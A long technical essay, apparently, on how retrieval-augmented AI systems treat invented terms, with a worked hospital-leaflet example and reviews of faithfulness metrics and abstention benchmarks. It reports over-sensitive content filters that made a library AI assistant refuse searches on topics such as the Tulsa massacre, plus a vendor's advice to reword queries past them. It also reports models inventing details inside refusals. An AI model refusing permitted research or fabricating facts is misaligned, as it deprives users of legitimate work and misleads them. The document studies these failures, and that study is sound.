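A "no match" result is only weak evidence that a term doesn't exist outside the corpus. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, the documentation for an AI tool in a library search product, lists material that the tool leaves out, including news content, retracted documents and anything from the publisher Elsevier or the journal archive JSTOR. A term that appears only in Elsevier's journals would get no match there, however well known it was.

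The step from "not found" to "probably does not exist" depends on how many real terms the search would miss. If *π* is the share of queries that are invented and *m* is the share of real terms that the search misses, then

$$P(\text{invented}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)m}$$

Suppose, as before, that 5% of queries use invented terms, and that an exact search never finds one. If the leaflets miss 40% of the real conditions that patients ask about, an empty result means only a 12% chance that the term is invented. If the hospital also searches a medical database that misses just 0.5% of real terms, the chance rises to 91%. Spelling and synonym checks matter as much as the size of the collection, because if patients misspell or reword one real term in ten and the system doesn't correct for it, the chance is only about 34%, however complete the database is.

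*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of abstention. In the first, the system's documents don't cover the topic at all. In the second, they cover the topic but lack the detail the user wants, and clarifying the question wouldn't supply it. The reply should tell the user which it is. If the user knows the missing detail, the system should ask for it, as when someone asks about their pension eligibility without giving their type of employment.

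The hospital would use the first kind of reply for "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and the second for the earlier question about how surgeons treat carotid stenosis. A system could easily confuse the two cases because the invented term contains a real one. It might classify the topic as covered and reply that the leaflets don't describe any treatment for urodynamic carotid stenosis, which implies that the disease exists.

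A familiar name can lead a system to answer without the relevant facts, as happened in one of Baidya's failed cases. Someone asked for Iceland's GDP, and the system's database had entries on the country's location and nickname but nothing on its economy. The component that selects between answering, asking and abstaining matched the name and selected answering, so another component generated an unsupported figure.

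Explicit rules were not enough to prevent such mistakes. One version of the system abstained on weak evidence only if its confidence score for the best passage was below 0.35 and fewer than 30% of the query's words appeared in the retrieved text. In the toy corpus, the top two passages contain two of the three words in "urodynamic carotid stenosis", so the rule could not apply to that query, and the system would abstain only if a separate model call classified the question as unanswerable.

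That version recognised 13.3% of the cases where it should have abstained, while a model trained on labelled examples recognised 58.1%. The two figures come from different test sets, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The trained model also chose the right action for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of questions in longer conversations, partly because its input limit cut off the earlier turns.

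### A blocked search that looked empty

A system may also have no results because the search never ran. In March 2025, Ex Libris released an AI research assistant for Summon, another of its library search products. Within a week, users reported error messages for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre". In *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question*, Singley (2025) describes getting errors at a school library in North Carolina for other terms, including "Rwandan genocide", "lynching" and "COVID-19". Ex Libris attributed the errors to its AI provider's safeguards and suggested different phrasing, such as "tulsa black wall street".

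Aaron Tay wrote about the problem a week after Singley, in the post *The AI powered Library Search That Refused to Search* (July 28, 2025). In *When AI Shadowbans Research*, McKissock (2025) identifies the cause as the content filter in Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that supplied the language model. The library still held sources on these subjects, but the assistant didn't show them. In the later retrospective, Tay describes the filters as moderation layers designed for chatbots and says he is unsure how serious the problem is.

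Ex Libris' parent company, Clarivate, acknowledged the problem in *Guardrails for Responsible AI*, which says that the filters turned out to be too sensitive as more people used the tools. After the company adjusted the settings, searches on genocide and civil rights history returned results, while requests for content such as instructions for building weapons remained blocked. McKissock also reported in September 2025 that the new settings had resolved the problem.

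The error message "We couldn't generate an answer for your question" could mean that the library had nothing, that the software had failed or that a filter had stopped the search. When Singley searched for the directors of the documentary *No Other Land*, most of their names produced this message, and Singley couldn't tell whether a filter had blocked them or the index had no material. HKUST Library warns in a guide that filtered keywords can lead to an error or to no results "even when relevant results do exist".

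Singley, a librarian, predicted that a student who got this message would change topic and probably tell nobody. Singley didn't test this, but a patient could easily react the same way. Clarivate lists self-harm and explicit content among the subjects that cloud providers' filters cover, so a hospital should test its system with questions about overdoses and about bladder and genital symptoms.

The search program should return a status, separate from its list of results, that shows whether the search finished, failed or was blocked. Otherwise, the answering model receives the same empty list whether the search found nothing, failed or was blocked. A filter can block the user's question or the model's draft answer. If it blocks only the answer, the search has already worked and the system can still show links to the documents.

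### Wording the reply

The system therefore needs at least four different messages. The table shows what the system must establish before using each one and gives possible wordings for "urodynamic carotid stenosis".

| Message | What the system must establish first | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Not in this corpus | A search of every leaflet finished and found neither the term nor a known variant | "None of our leaflets mentions 'urodynamic carotid stenosis'." |
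| Not found anywhere searched | The same is true of every other source named in the reply | "I found no use of this term in our leaflets, the medical dictionary or PubMed." |
| Probably does not exist | Sources that would almost certainly include a real condition don't have it, and the spelling is right | "This is probably not an established medical term. It may combine two entries in your letter." |
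| Search failed or blocked | The search program reported an error or a block | "The search didn't finish, so I can't tell whether our leaflets cover this. Please try again or call the clinic." |

In most cases the hospital should add the nearest concepts to the first message:

> None of our leaflets mentions "urodynamic carotid stenosis". We do have one on carotid stenosis, a narrowing of an artery in the neck, and one on urodynamic tests, which check how the bladder works. These are separate things. Does your letter mention either of them?

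This reply quotes the patient's wording so the patient can compare it with the letter. It uses the leaflets' names for the real concepts and states that they are separate, because a patient might take "related topics" to mean that the leaflets describe the same illness. The question at the end may help the system find the right leaflet on the next turn.

Answers should not use polite phrases that imply the disease is real. "There is limited information on urodynamic carotid stenosis" suggests that the disease exists but is rare, and Consensus gave the same impression of rectal meningioma. "We can't discuss your condition" is worse because it also implies that the patient has the disease.

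The model can choose the right message only if its prompt includes the result of the exact search. Xie and colleagues found that models declined to answer far more often when the retrieved text indicated that there was no answer. The system can add a line to the prompt, next to the carotid passage, such as "An exact search of all 950 leaflets found no use of this term".

### False details inside a refusal

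A reply that correctly declines to explain an invented term can still contain made-up claims about a real one. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions in PhantomBench, sampled from different models and types of question. Of these, 23 (35.9%) contained specific factual claims about related concepts. Jung and Gonen checked these claims on the web and found wrong or made-up details in 11 of the 23 replies, or 17.2% of all 64 (Wilson interval about 10% to 28%).

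One question was where the "Delta Air train crash" took place. Mistral 7B replied that the incident was not widely known, but then described a Delta shuttle train colliding at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. Qwen 3 8B also said that the event didn't appear to be well documented, but added a story about a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had grounded a Delta plane.

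These models had no documents, so the rate may be lower in a RAG system that can describe the related concept from a retrieved passage. But the labelled suggestion asks the model to talk about something similar after declining, which is what went wrong here. The hospital can reduce the risk by having a program write the no-match sentence from a fixed template and copy the description of carotid stenosis word for word from the leaflet. If the model writes the description itself, the hospital should check it against the leaflet, even when the reply has passed as an abstention.

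## What faithfulness scores measure and how a wrong match passes them

A faithfulness score measures how far the retrieved text supports the claims in an answer. A hospital would probably consider using one to monitor every reply its system gives, because models often add details that their sources don't contain. But when the system matches an invented concept to a real document about something else, an answer can follow that document perfectly and score well.

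Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a version of the score that needs no answer key. A language model, GPT-3.5 in their experiments, receives the question and the answer and splits the answer into short statements. It then receives the retrieved text and decides whether that text supports each statement, with a brief explanation before the yes or no. The score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

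where |*S*| is the number of statements and |*V*| is the number that the model marked as supported.

A faithful answer isn't necessarily true. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect retrieved context. A true answer can also be unfaithful. Aaron Tay's *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (2025) gives the example of a passage that describes the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date but not its location. An answer that puts the tower in Paris isn't faithful to that passage.

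Tay argues that academic users should prefer faithful systems, even when a source is wrong, because readers can check a faithful claim. That argument is weaker for a forced match, because checking the details against the leaflet only makes the answer more convincing.

### How the example scores 0.8 and then 1.0

Suppose the hospital has a fuller leaflet on carotid stenosis, which contains four facts: the condition is a narrowing of an artery in the neck, fatty deposits are the usual cause, it can lead to a stroke, and an ultrasound scan can detect it. A patient asks what urodynamic carotid stenosis is. The system repeats the four facts and adds that urodynamic carotid stenosis is another name for carotid stenosis.

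The leaflet supports four of the answer's five claims, so the answer's faithfulness score is 4/5, or 0.8. The unsupported claim is the one that falsely equates the invented concept with a real one.

With silent substitution, the system gives the same four facts but omits the sentence about the name. The leaflet now supports all four claims, so the score rises to 1.0. The patient is worse off, because the omitted sentence might have prompted a second look at the referral letter.

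A long answer can also score well when it states the false equivalence outright. An answer with *n* supported claims and one false equivalence scores *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.90 with nine supported claims and 0.95 with nineteen. A hospital that reviews only answers scoring below 0.9 would miss every such answer with nine or more supported claims.

Averaging faithfulness scores over many replies doesn't expose wrong matches either. The earlier illustrative test had 22 stated equivalences and 30 silent substitutions. If each stated equivalence scored 0.8 and each silent substitution scored 1.0, these 52 wrong replies would average 0.92.

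The figure of 0.8 also depends on how the model splits the answer into claims and how strictly those claims are checked. A real reply would probably use pronouns, as in "It can lead to a stroke". If the model replaces "it" with "carotid stenosis", the score is 0.8. If the model uses "urodynamic carotid stenosis" instead, a strict check would reject all five claims and the score would fall to 0. A lenient check that treats the two names as interchangeable would accept all five and give 1.0.

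A builder could use this by telling the model to make every claim about the user's own term. Silent substitution would then produce statements such as "Urodynamic carotid stenosis is a narrowing of an artery in the neck", which the leaflet doesn't support. Like the identity check, this approach would need sources for true synonyms, and it still needs testing.

A strict check can also reject sound inferences. Tay gave NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from the user's documents, a statement that Lee Kuan Yew was Prime Minister of Singapore from January 1, 1959. Asked whether Lee was born after January 2 of that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o inferred that he wasn't, but NotebookLM did not. In Tay's other tests, NotebookLM had been unusually good at avoiding claims that its sources didn't support. The products have changed since early 2025, but anyone who writes instructions for a faithfulness judge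 still has to decide how much inference to allow.

A good reply can even get a lower score than a bad one. "None of our leaflets mentions urodynamic carotid stenosis" is a claim about the whole collection, and no sentence in the retrieved text states it. A judge that looks for a supporting sentence would give it 0. If the splitting step finds no factual claims in the reply, the formula divides zero by zero. No-match answers therefore need to be scored separately, using the record of what the search covered.

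### Measures that include the question

Faithfulness compares the answer with the text, so an obvious remedy is to bring in the question. Es and colleagues proposed a second measure, answer relevance, which works backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it might be answering. An encoder turns these and the original question into embeddings, and the score is their average similarity:

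$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{q}_i)$$

For the silent substitution, the model would probably write "What is carotid stenosis?" In the toy corpus, that question's embedding is (2, 0, 0) and the original's is (2, 1, 0), so the score is 0.89. The search made the forced match despite this same gap. An answer that states the false equivalence could score even higher because it contains the invented name, so the model might write the patient's exact question, which would score 1.00.

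An answer of only "The documents contain nothing on this" would score badly. The model might generate a question about what the documents contain, with an embedding of (0, 0, 2), and the score would be 0. Es and colleagues state that the measure doesn't assess factual accuracy, so a high score for a false answer is consistent with its design. The generated question is more useful than the score here, because a program can compare its wording with the original question and detect that "urodynamic" is missing.

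Context relevance, the third measure in *Ragas*, leaves out the answer and compares the question with the retrieved text. A model extracts the sentences that could help answer the question, and the score is

$$CR = \frac{\text{number of extracted sentences}}{\text{number of sentences in the retrieved text}}$$

The prompt tells the model to return "Insufficient Information" if it judges that the text can't answer the question. This could catch the forced match before the system writes an answer. But the model may extract the definition of carotid stenosis because it looks helpful. If it extracts four sentences from a ten-sentence leaflet, the score is 0.4, and a genuine question about carotid stenosis could get the same score from that leaflet. A good leaflet can also score low just because it is long.

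Es and colleagues compared all three measures with human judgement on WikiEval, a set they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. For each question, people chose the better of two answers or two pieces of context. Faithfulness matched their choice 95% of the time, answer relevance 78% and context relevance 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

The 95% is less reassuring than it looks, because the faithfulness test compared two ChatGPT answers about events after its training data ended, one written from the page and one written without it. Those answers differ far more than "carotid stenosis" and "urodynamic carotid stenosis" do. ChatGPT also wrote the questions, under an instruction that the page must fully answer them, so none tested what happens when the page is about something else.

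Citation support is stricter because it checks each claim against the document cited for it. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) uses one such measure, CiteF1, for answers that draw on text, images, audio and video. If the false equivalence cited the carotid leaflet, it should fail this check, because the leaflet never mentions the invented name. The silent substitution would pass because its four facts are all correct and correctly cited.

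A faithfulness score also depends on how it is implemented. When *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* applied the *Ragas* faithfulness score, it checked each claim against one document at a time because of limits on input length. Suppose one hospital document expands an abbreviation and another describes the condition. A correct answer that uses the abbreviation needs both documents, so checking each one separately could reject it. A builder who uses a list of synonyms to approve terms as equivalent should give the judge that list together with the leaflet.

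### RAGTruth and its human labels

Published evaluations of faithfulness have mostly tested whether models stick to the text they receive. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data and customer reviews, and summarised news articles.

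Two human annotators independently highlighted every stretch of text that contradicted the source or added something to it, and a third reviewed large disagreements. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error and 78.8% of the time on which words to highlight. Overall, 43.1% of responses contained at least one such error. On the question-answering task the rate was 29.1%, ranging from about 5% for GPT-4 to about 52% for the smallest Llama model.

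The annotators also marked unsupported statements that might be true, such as the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues counted these as hallucinations but gave them an extra label. On the question-answering task, 846 of the 2,927 marked stretches of text (29%) had this label. A hospital could use a similar label to separate harmless general knowledge from false equivalences, which the basic score treats the same way.

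RAGTruth comes closer to the forced-match problem than most evaluations of its kind because, under its question-answering prompt, the model should reply that it is unable to answer if the passages don't contain the answer. But the questions come from MS MARCO, and Niu and colleagues didn't add invented terms or ask the annotators to mark whether a response had changed the subject.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to prepare for an ultrasound, but the printed part of the answer is about when in a pregnancy to book one. The printed annotation marks only an error in the range of weeks. Comparing the response with the passages wouldn't reveal that the advice on timing is a poor answer to the question.

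Niu and colleagues also tested automatic detectors on the same data. For question answering, GPT-4 Turbo caught 90.6% of the responses with hallucinations, but only 33.2% of the responses it flagged had one. A small Llama model that they trained on RAGTruth caught 76.3%, and 61.6% of the responses it flagged had one. These detectors are old, but *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) evaluates a new one on the same dataset, so recent results can still reflect how well a method finds mistakes made by models from 2023.

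The mistakes of stronger models may look different. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that an embedding-based measure gave higher average scores to GPT-4's hallucinated answers than to its supported ones. The average is weak evidence, because the test split contained only 146 GPT-4 answers, and at GPT-4's overall rate only about six of them would have been hallucinated. Still, one hallucinated answer, about cleaning a laptop keyboard, illustrates how an unsupported claim can score well. It got the maximum score because its wording was so close to the passages.

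### FACTS Grounding and its judges

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Google researchers, uses longer documents and a stricter rule. Its 1,719 examples each contain a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only that document. Half the examples are private so that developers can't tune their models to them. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

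Under this rule, the answer that scored 0.8 under *Ragas* would fail, however many true facts surrounded the false equivalence. But the silent substitution would still pass the grounding check, because each of its claims is in the leaflet.

A further check disqualifies responses that don't address the request. Jacovi and colleagues added it because a model could otherwise score well with short, empty answers, such as replying that wind energy is clean but has challenges when the user wanted a list of advantages and disadvantages. In principle, the check could also catch a silent substitution. In the original version, three language models judged each response, and all three had to agree to disqualify it.

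On a test set of 450 labelled responses, the published error rates imply that the three judges individually missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the responses that should have been disqualified. Because all three had to agree to disqualify a response, together they could have caught at most 19%. The published examples of disqualified responses are vague answers rather than answers about the wrong subject, so the judges' error rate on silent substitution is unknown.

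*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same requests for a second version but changed the grounding judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The original judges had accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded responses in a labelled test. The published precision and recall imply that, on a different test set, GPT-5 accepted about 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 51%. A judge that accepts this many ungrounded responses could easily miss a false equivalence, especially one between two similar medical names.

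These are the grounding scores for some of the models, as of December 2025.

| Model | Responses counted as accurate (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

The scores don't cover any model released in 2026. They also can't show progress since the first version, in which the best model scored 83.6%, because the judges changed. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own models' responses about 3 points higher on average. In the new table, the four best models come from the same two companies as the judges. But several OpenAI models did badly, so favouritism can't explain most of the differences.

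People wrote each request to be answered from a particular document, so the supplied document is the right one by design. No request depends on an invented term like "urodynamic carotid stenosis". Cheng and colleagues' suite also includes FACTS Search, in which models search the web themselves, so a wrong match is possible. However, three people had to confirm that each of its 1,884 questions had one correct answer, which rules out questions about things that don't exist.

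A tester could adapt the FACTS method by putting invented terms into the requests. The tester would also have to change the eligibility instructions, or the judges might disqualify a correct answer of "no match" for failing to address the request.

### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has run a leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. Models write short summaries of articles, and Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The models receive only an article and an instruction to summarise it, so the test doesn't include a search or a question.

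By early 2025, the best models had hallucination rates near zero. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had the lowest, at 0.8%, according to *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 that were often longer and harder, including legal, medical and technical texts. Rates rose sharply, with the lowest now 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%.

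Vectara's hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. To keep a model from topping the chart by refusing often, Vectara reports the share of articles each model did summarise, and its chart of the best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%. But a model can't summarise the wrong article in this test, so the ranking doesn't measure whether it would decline to define an invented disease.

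Vectara's researchers also developed FaithJudge because they had found limitations in existing detectors. It gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked, then uses that model to judge new outputs. It covers summaries, question answering and writing from structured data. On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest hallucination rate of the selected models, 6.26%, and Qwen2.5-72B the highest, 20.74%. The rate for o3-mini-high is 12.52%, about sixteen times its rate on the old leaderboard. The tasks and the judge differ, so the increase doesn't mean that the model got worse, and a hallucination rate means little without the name of the test.

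Labelled examples might help a judge with false equivalences. The hospital could show the judge some of its own labelled replies, including silent substitutions and correct answers about synonyms, and then test the judge on others it hasn't seen. Examples from summaries alone probably wouldn't help much, because they contain no question for the answer to depart from.

The table compares the designs. A text is "assumed right" if the score depends only on whether the response agrees with it.

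| Evaluation | Material | Judge | Is the supplied text assumed right? | Invented queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses on three tasks | People | Yes, although the passages may lack an answer | Not included by design |
| FACTS Grounding | 1,719 requests with documents | Three language models, later two | Yes | None |
| Vectara's leaderboard | More than 7,700 articles to summarise | HHEM, a detection model | Yes | None, because there are no queries |
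| FaithJudge | Summaries, answers and structured data | A language model with human-marked examples | Yes | Not a test category |

A high score on any of these is still useful because it suggests that a model will describe carotid stenosis accurately when given the carotid leaflet. The hospital needs a separate test of whether the model detects that the patient asked about something else.

### Real sources for claims they don't support

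Tests of complete products can catch more, because they include the search and the user's question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI legal research tools with 202 queries. These included ordinary research questions and questions with false premises, such as why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, when she had joined the majority.

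Legal experts judged whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. An answer was "misgrounded" if a source it cited for a key claim didn't support that claim, and the study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. The hallucination rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and for Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, about 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal search. Although Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate, it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries.

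A forced match can produce a misgrounded answer if the system cites a real case for a claim about a different one. An answer can also be misgrounded when the tool finds the right case but misreads it. A silent substitution may not be misgrounded, since its source may support every sentence. The test could still catch it because the experts also judged whether the answer responded correctly to the question.

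Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of its Westlaw tool, which is meant for such research. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. The company also said that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy. That is a fair point about typical use, because the study deliberately included difficult queries. LexisNexis had promised that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, but a citation can link to a real case that doesn't support the claim. The tests took place in 2024, so the rates may not apply to the current products.

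In 2026, Tay tested the narrower claim that academic search tools don't invent references. Tay ran 50 references from Consensus and 50 from a similar tool, Undermind, through a service that compares references with scholarly databases. The service matched 93 with high confidence, including 14 that had small errors such as a wrong year. Tay checked the other seven by hand and found they were all real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or a garbled title.

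None of the 100 references was invented. Tay calls the check small and informal, and the true rate of invented references could be as high as about 3.7% based on the Wilson interval, but the result agrees with two earlier studies of similar tools. One of those studies also found that the tools sometimes returned real papers that weren't relevant to the request, which is similar to a forced match.

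Tay explains why these tools can nearly eliminate invented references. The system gives each retrieved paper a label, such as R1, and the model puts the labels in its draft. Ordinary code checks that each label belongs to a retrieved paper, and the model must rewrite the answer if one doesn't. Code also adds the final links, so the model never writes the reference itself.

This check doesn't stop forced matches, and neither does Consensus's guarantee that its cited papers are real. Tay says the harder remaining problem is real papers cited for claims they don't support, but the check of 100 references didn't measure how often this happens.

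Tay's 2025 article gives an example of such an error. Tay asked several tools whether a search method based on embeddings retrieves more papers co-authored by men. The paper in question had measured gender-related concepts in the text of the results and hadn't examined who wrote them. Elicit, Undermind, SciSpace and others had the right paper but still answered yes, conflating gender-related concepts in the text with the authors' gender.

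A check of individual claims could catch that answer if the judge didn't make the same mistake. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which compares each claim with the full text of the cited paper and labels it supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. But the claims in a silent substitution would still count as supported.

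## What benchmarks of declining to answer show

Some benchmarks include questions that a system should decline, so a model can't score well just by repeating a document about something else. How much they reveal about forced matches depends on how the testers made the questions unanswerable and whether the tested system ran its own search.

### Two kinds of error

An early example is RGB, the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark, which covers English and Chinese. According to *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026), RGB introduced "negative rejection", a test of whether a system declines when the retrieved documents lack the answer.

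Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, built a similar test, NoMIRACL, in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions after reading the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. A search that combined word matching with embeddings returned up to ten passages per question. The annotators judged each passage, and questions with no relevant passages went into the "non-relevant" subset. One such question was what "AC" stands for on a calculator button. The search returned a passage about calculators that didn't contain the answer, and another about AC voltage controllers, where the letters mean something else.

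The tested models received the question and the passages, and had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". Thakur and colleagues calculated two rates:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad\qquad\text{error rate}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

The first covers questions with no relevant passage, where *FP* is the number of wrong "yes" replies and *TN* the number of correct "I don't know" replies. The second covers questions with at least one relevant passage, where *FN* is the number of wrong "I don't know" replies and *TP* the number of correct "yes" replies.

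Some models from 2023, including versions of Llama 2 and Orca 2, had hallucination rates above 88%. On the English questions, Llama 2 70B classified the answer as present every time there was a relevant passage, giving it an error rate of zero, but it also did so 97.6% of the time when there wasn't one. Its error rate is therefore almost no evidence of its ability to judge passages. Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest average hallucination rate, 17.4%, but its error rate was above 40%.

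Changing the prompt mostly lowered either the error rate or the hallucination rate while raising the other. Repeating the instructions at the end cut Mistral 7B's error rate from 25.5% to 10.3% but raised its hallucination rate from 40.0% to 55.9%. Asking it to explain its reasoning first raised its error rate to 33.8% but lowered its hallucination rate to 30.3%. Training Mistral 7B on NoMIRACL's own examples raised both rates.

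Hallucination rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the small Wikipedias in these languages gave the search fewer convincing wrong passages to return. This would fit Amiraz and colleagues' finding that the most relevant-looking wrong passages do the most damage. But NoMIRACL doesn't ask the model to write an answer, so it can't show whether the answer would have given a user a false equivalence.

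### Requests made from the system's own corpus

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* describes UAEval4RAG, a framework that tests a whole system, including its search. A language model receives a random passage from whatever corpus the system uses and writes a request of a given type, such as one with a false premise. A model then checks that the request fits the type. For requests outside the corpus, the framework collects recent news articles, writes a question from each one, and keeps the question only if no passage retrieved from the corpus answers it.

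Another model then judges whether each reply is acceptable. The criteria depend on the type of request, so asking for clarification is acceptable when the user has left out essential information. The three models tested as judges agreed with human labels 81–84% of the time.

The table gives results for two Wikipedia-based corpora. Each percentage for unanswerable requests covers 100 requests.

| Model and corpus | Answerable questions correct (%) | False premise, acceptable (%) | Outside the corpus, acceptable (%) | Missing details, acceptable (%) |
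|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 84.8 | 81 | 81 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TriviaQA | 85.2 | 94 | 95 | 30 |
| Gemini Pro, TriviaQA | 74.8 | 74 | 77 | 34 |
| GPT-4o, MuSiQue | 37.4 | 77 | 85 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MuSiQue | 30.2 | 93 | 97 | 70 |
| Gemini Pro, MuSiQue | 15.6 | 73 | 79 | 50 |

The false-premise column comes closest to the hospital's problem. One example asks for the date and time when the first Disney Resort in Georgia was established, though no such resort exists. A similarity search would probably return passages about real Disney resorts, and a model could mistakenly give the date for one of them. The models handled most such requests acceptably, which is encouraging, but they date from 2024, and the benchmark doesn't record how the unacceptable replies went wrong. Some may have given a real resort's date, and others may have invented one.

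The search settings also mattered. On TriviaQA with OpenAI's embeddings, adding GPT-4o as a reranker raised the share of acceptable replies to unanswerable requests from 49.0% to 54.3%. But the system answered only 77.6% of the answerable questions correctly, down from 88.4%, partly because it attempted fewer of them.

*Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* used the same measures with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its own test set has 3,048 unanswerable requests that involve facts from several passages.

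### Answerable questions with something removed or changed

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 questions that every leading model in its test could answer from a Wikipedia passage. Four language models then altered the question or the passage, following one of 176 recipes for introducing six kinds of flaw, including contradictions, missing facts and false premises. All four had to approve each of the 1,600 cases that entered the benchmark. A second set of 1,506 cases gave the models being tested ten passages per question instead of one.

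Models had to answer or return a code that named the flaw, and a refusal counted as correct only if the code was right. With one passage, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 73.0%. With ten, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1%. Some of the failures were refusals with the wrong code, so the models refused more often than these scores indicate.

Models often reported that information was missing when the actual flaw was different. For an invented disease, that explanation would wrongly imply that the disease exists.

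The paper's examples of a false premise include a question about a company's non-existent "Mars division", which resembles an invented concept. But Muhamed and colleagues define a false premise as one that the supplied text contradicts, and a leaflet on carotid stenosis doesn't contradict the existence of a urodynamic form. They also supplied the text themselves, so the results don't include search errors.

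Refusal rates were lower still in another test of language models. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 491 queries from Chinese business systems in fields including medicine, law and energy. Their benchmark has 227 "knowledge gap" cases, in which the documents given to the models are on the right topic but don't contain enough evidence to answer. Only 12 of these gaps occurred naturally, and the researchers constructed the other 215.

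Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined to answer in 6.6% of these cases, GPT-4.1 in 10.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 33.6% and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 13 models, in 42.7%. With 227 cases, the Wilson interval for the best score is about 36% to 49%.

These low rates may have causes other than poor judgement of evidence. The original queries came with an average of 8.4 instructions about role, format and content, which may have distracted the models from the missing evidence. The judge was also told to count an answer from the model's own knowledge as a failure. That rule would be fair for an invented term, but in other cases such an answer can be correct.

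About 70% of the knowledge-gap cases included rules for handling evidence, such as citing sources or reporting gaps. Only two of the 13 models declined significantly more often with these rules. This seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that permission to abstain helped. But the rules varied, and Miao and colleagues compared queries that had rules with different queries that didn't, so the queries with rules may have been harder.

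### Mixed results for reasoning models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning training often made models worse at declining to answer, even though a model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to notice that a passage is about something else. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some have a false premise, and others leave out information or depend on opinion. For three mathematics and science datasets, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting the background that came before them.

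The models received each question with any accompanying text but no search tool. A small Llama model judged whether they abstained and matched human labels 88% of the time. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Two models with added reasoning training, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often made up the missing background and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Allowing them to reason for longer generally made them more accurate on answerable questions and less likely to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap. Reasoning models partly recognize internally when a problem can't be solved but fail to say so.

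Miao and colleagues found the opposite. In knowledge-gap cases, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B declined 18.1 percentage points more often than the ordinary version. Muhamed and colleagues found a gain of less than one point when they gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning.

The three results can all be right because the studies changed different things. The first two compare models with different training, while the third changes only how long one model can reason. A model rewarded only for correct answers to solvable problems gets little practice at declining, whereas other reasoning training may include that practice. The hospital can't infer much from the word "reasoning" in a model's description, so it should test the exact model and setting it plans to use.

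Model size didn't reliably predict abstention either. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same average rate. Results varied much more by dataset, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

Their definition of abstention includes a direct answer with a caveat. A reply that explained urodynamic carotid stenosis in detail and then expressed some uncertainty might pass, depending on the judge, so a high abstention score is less reassuring for a hospital.

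### Replies that decline and then answer

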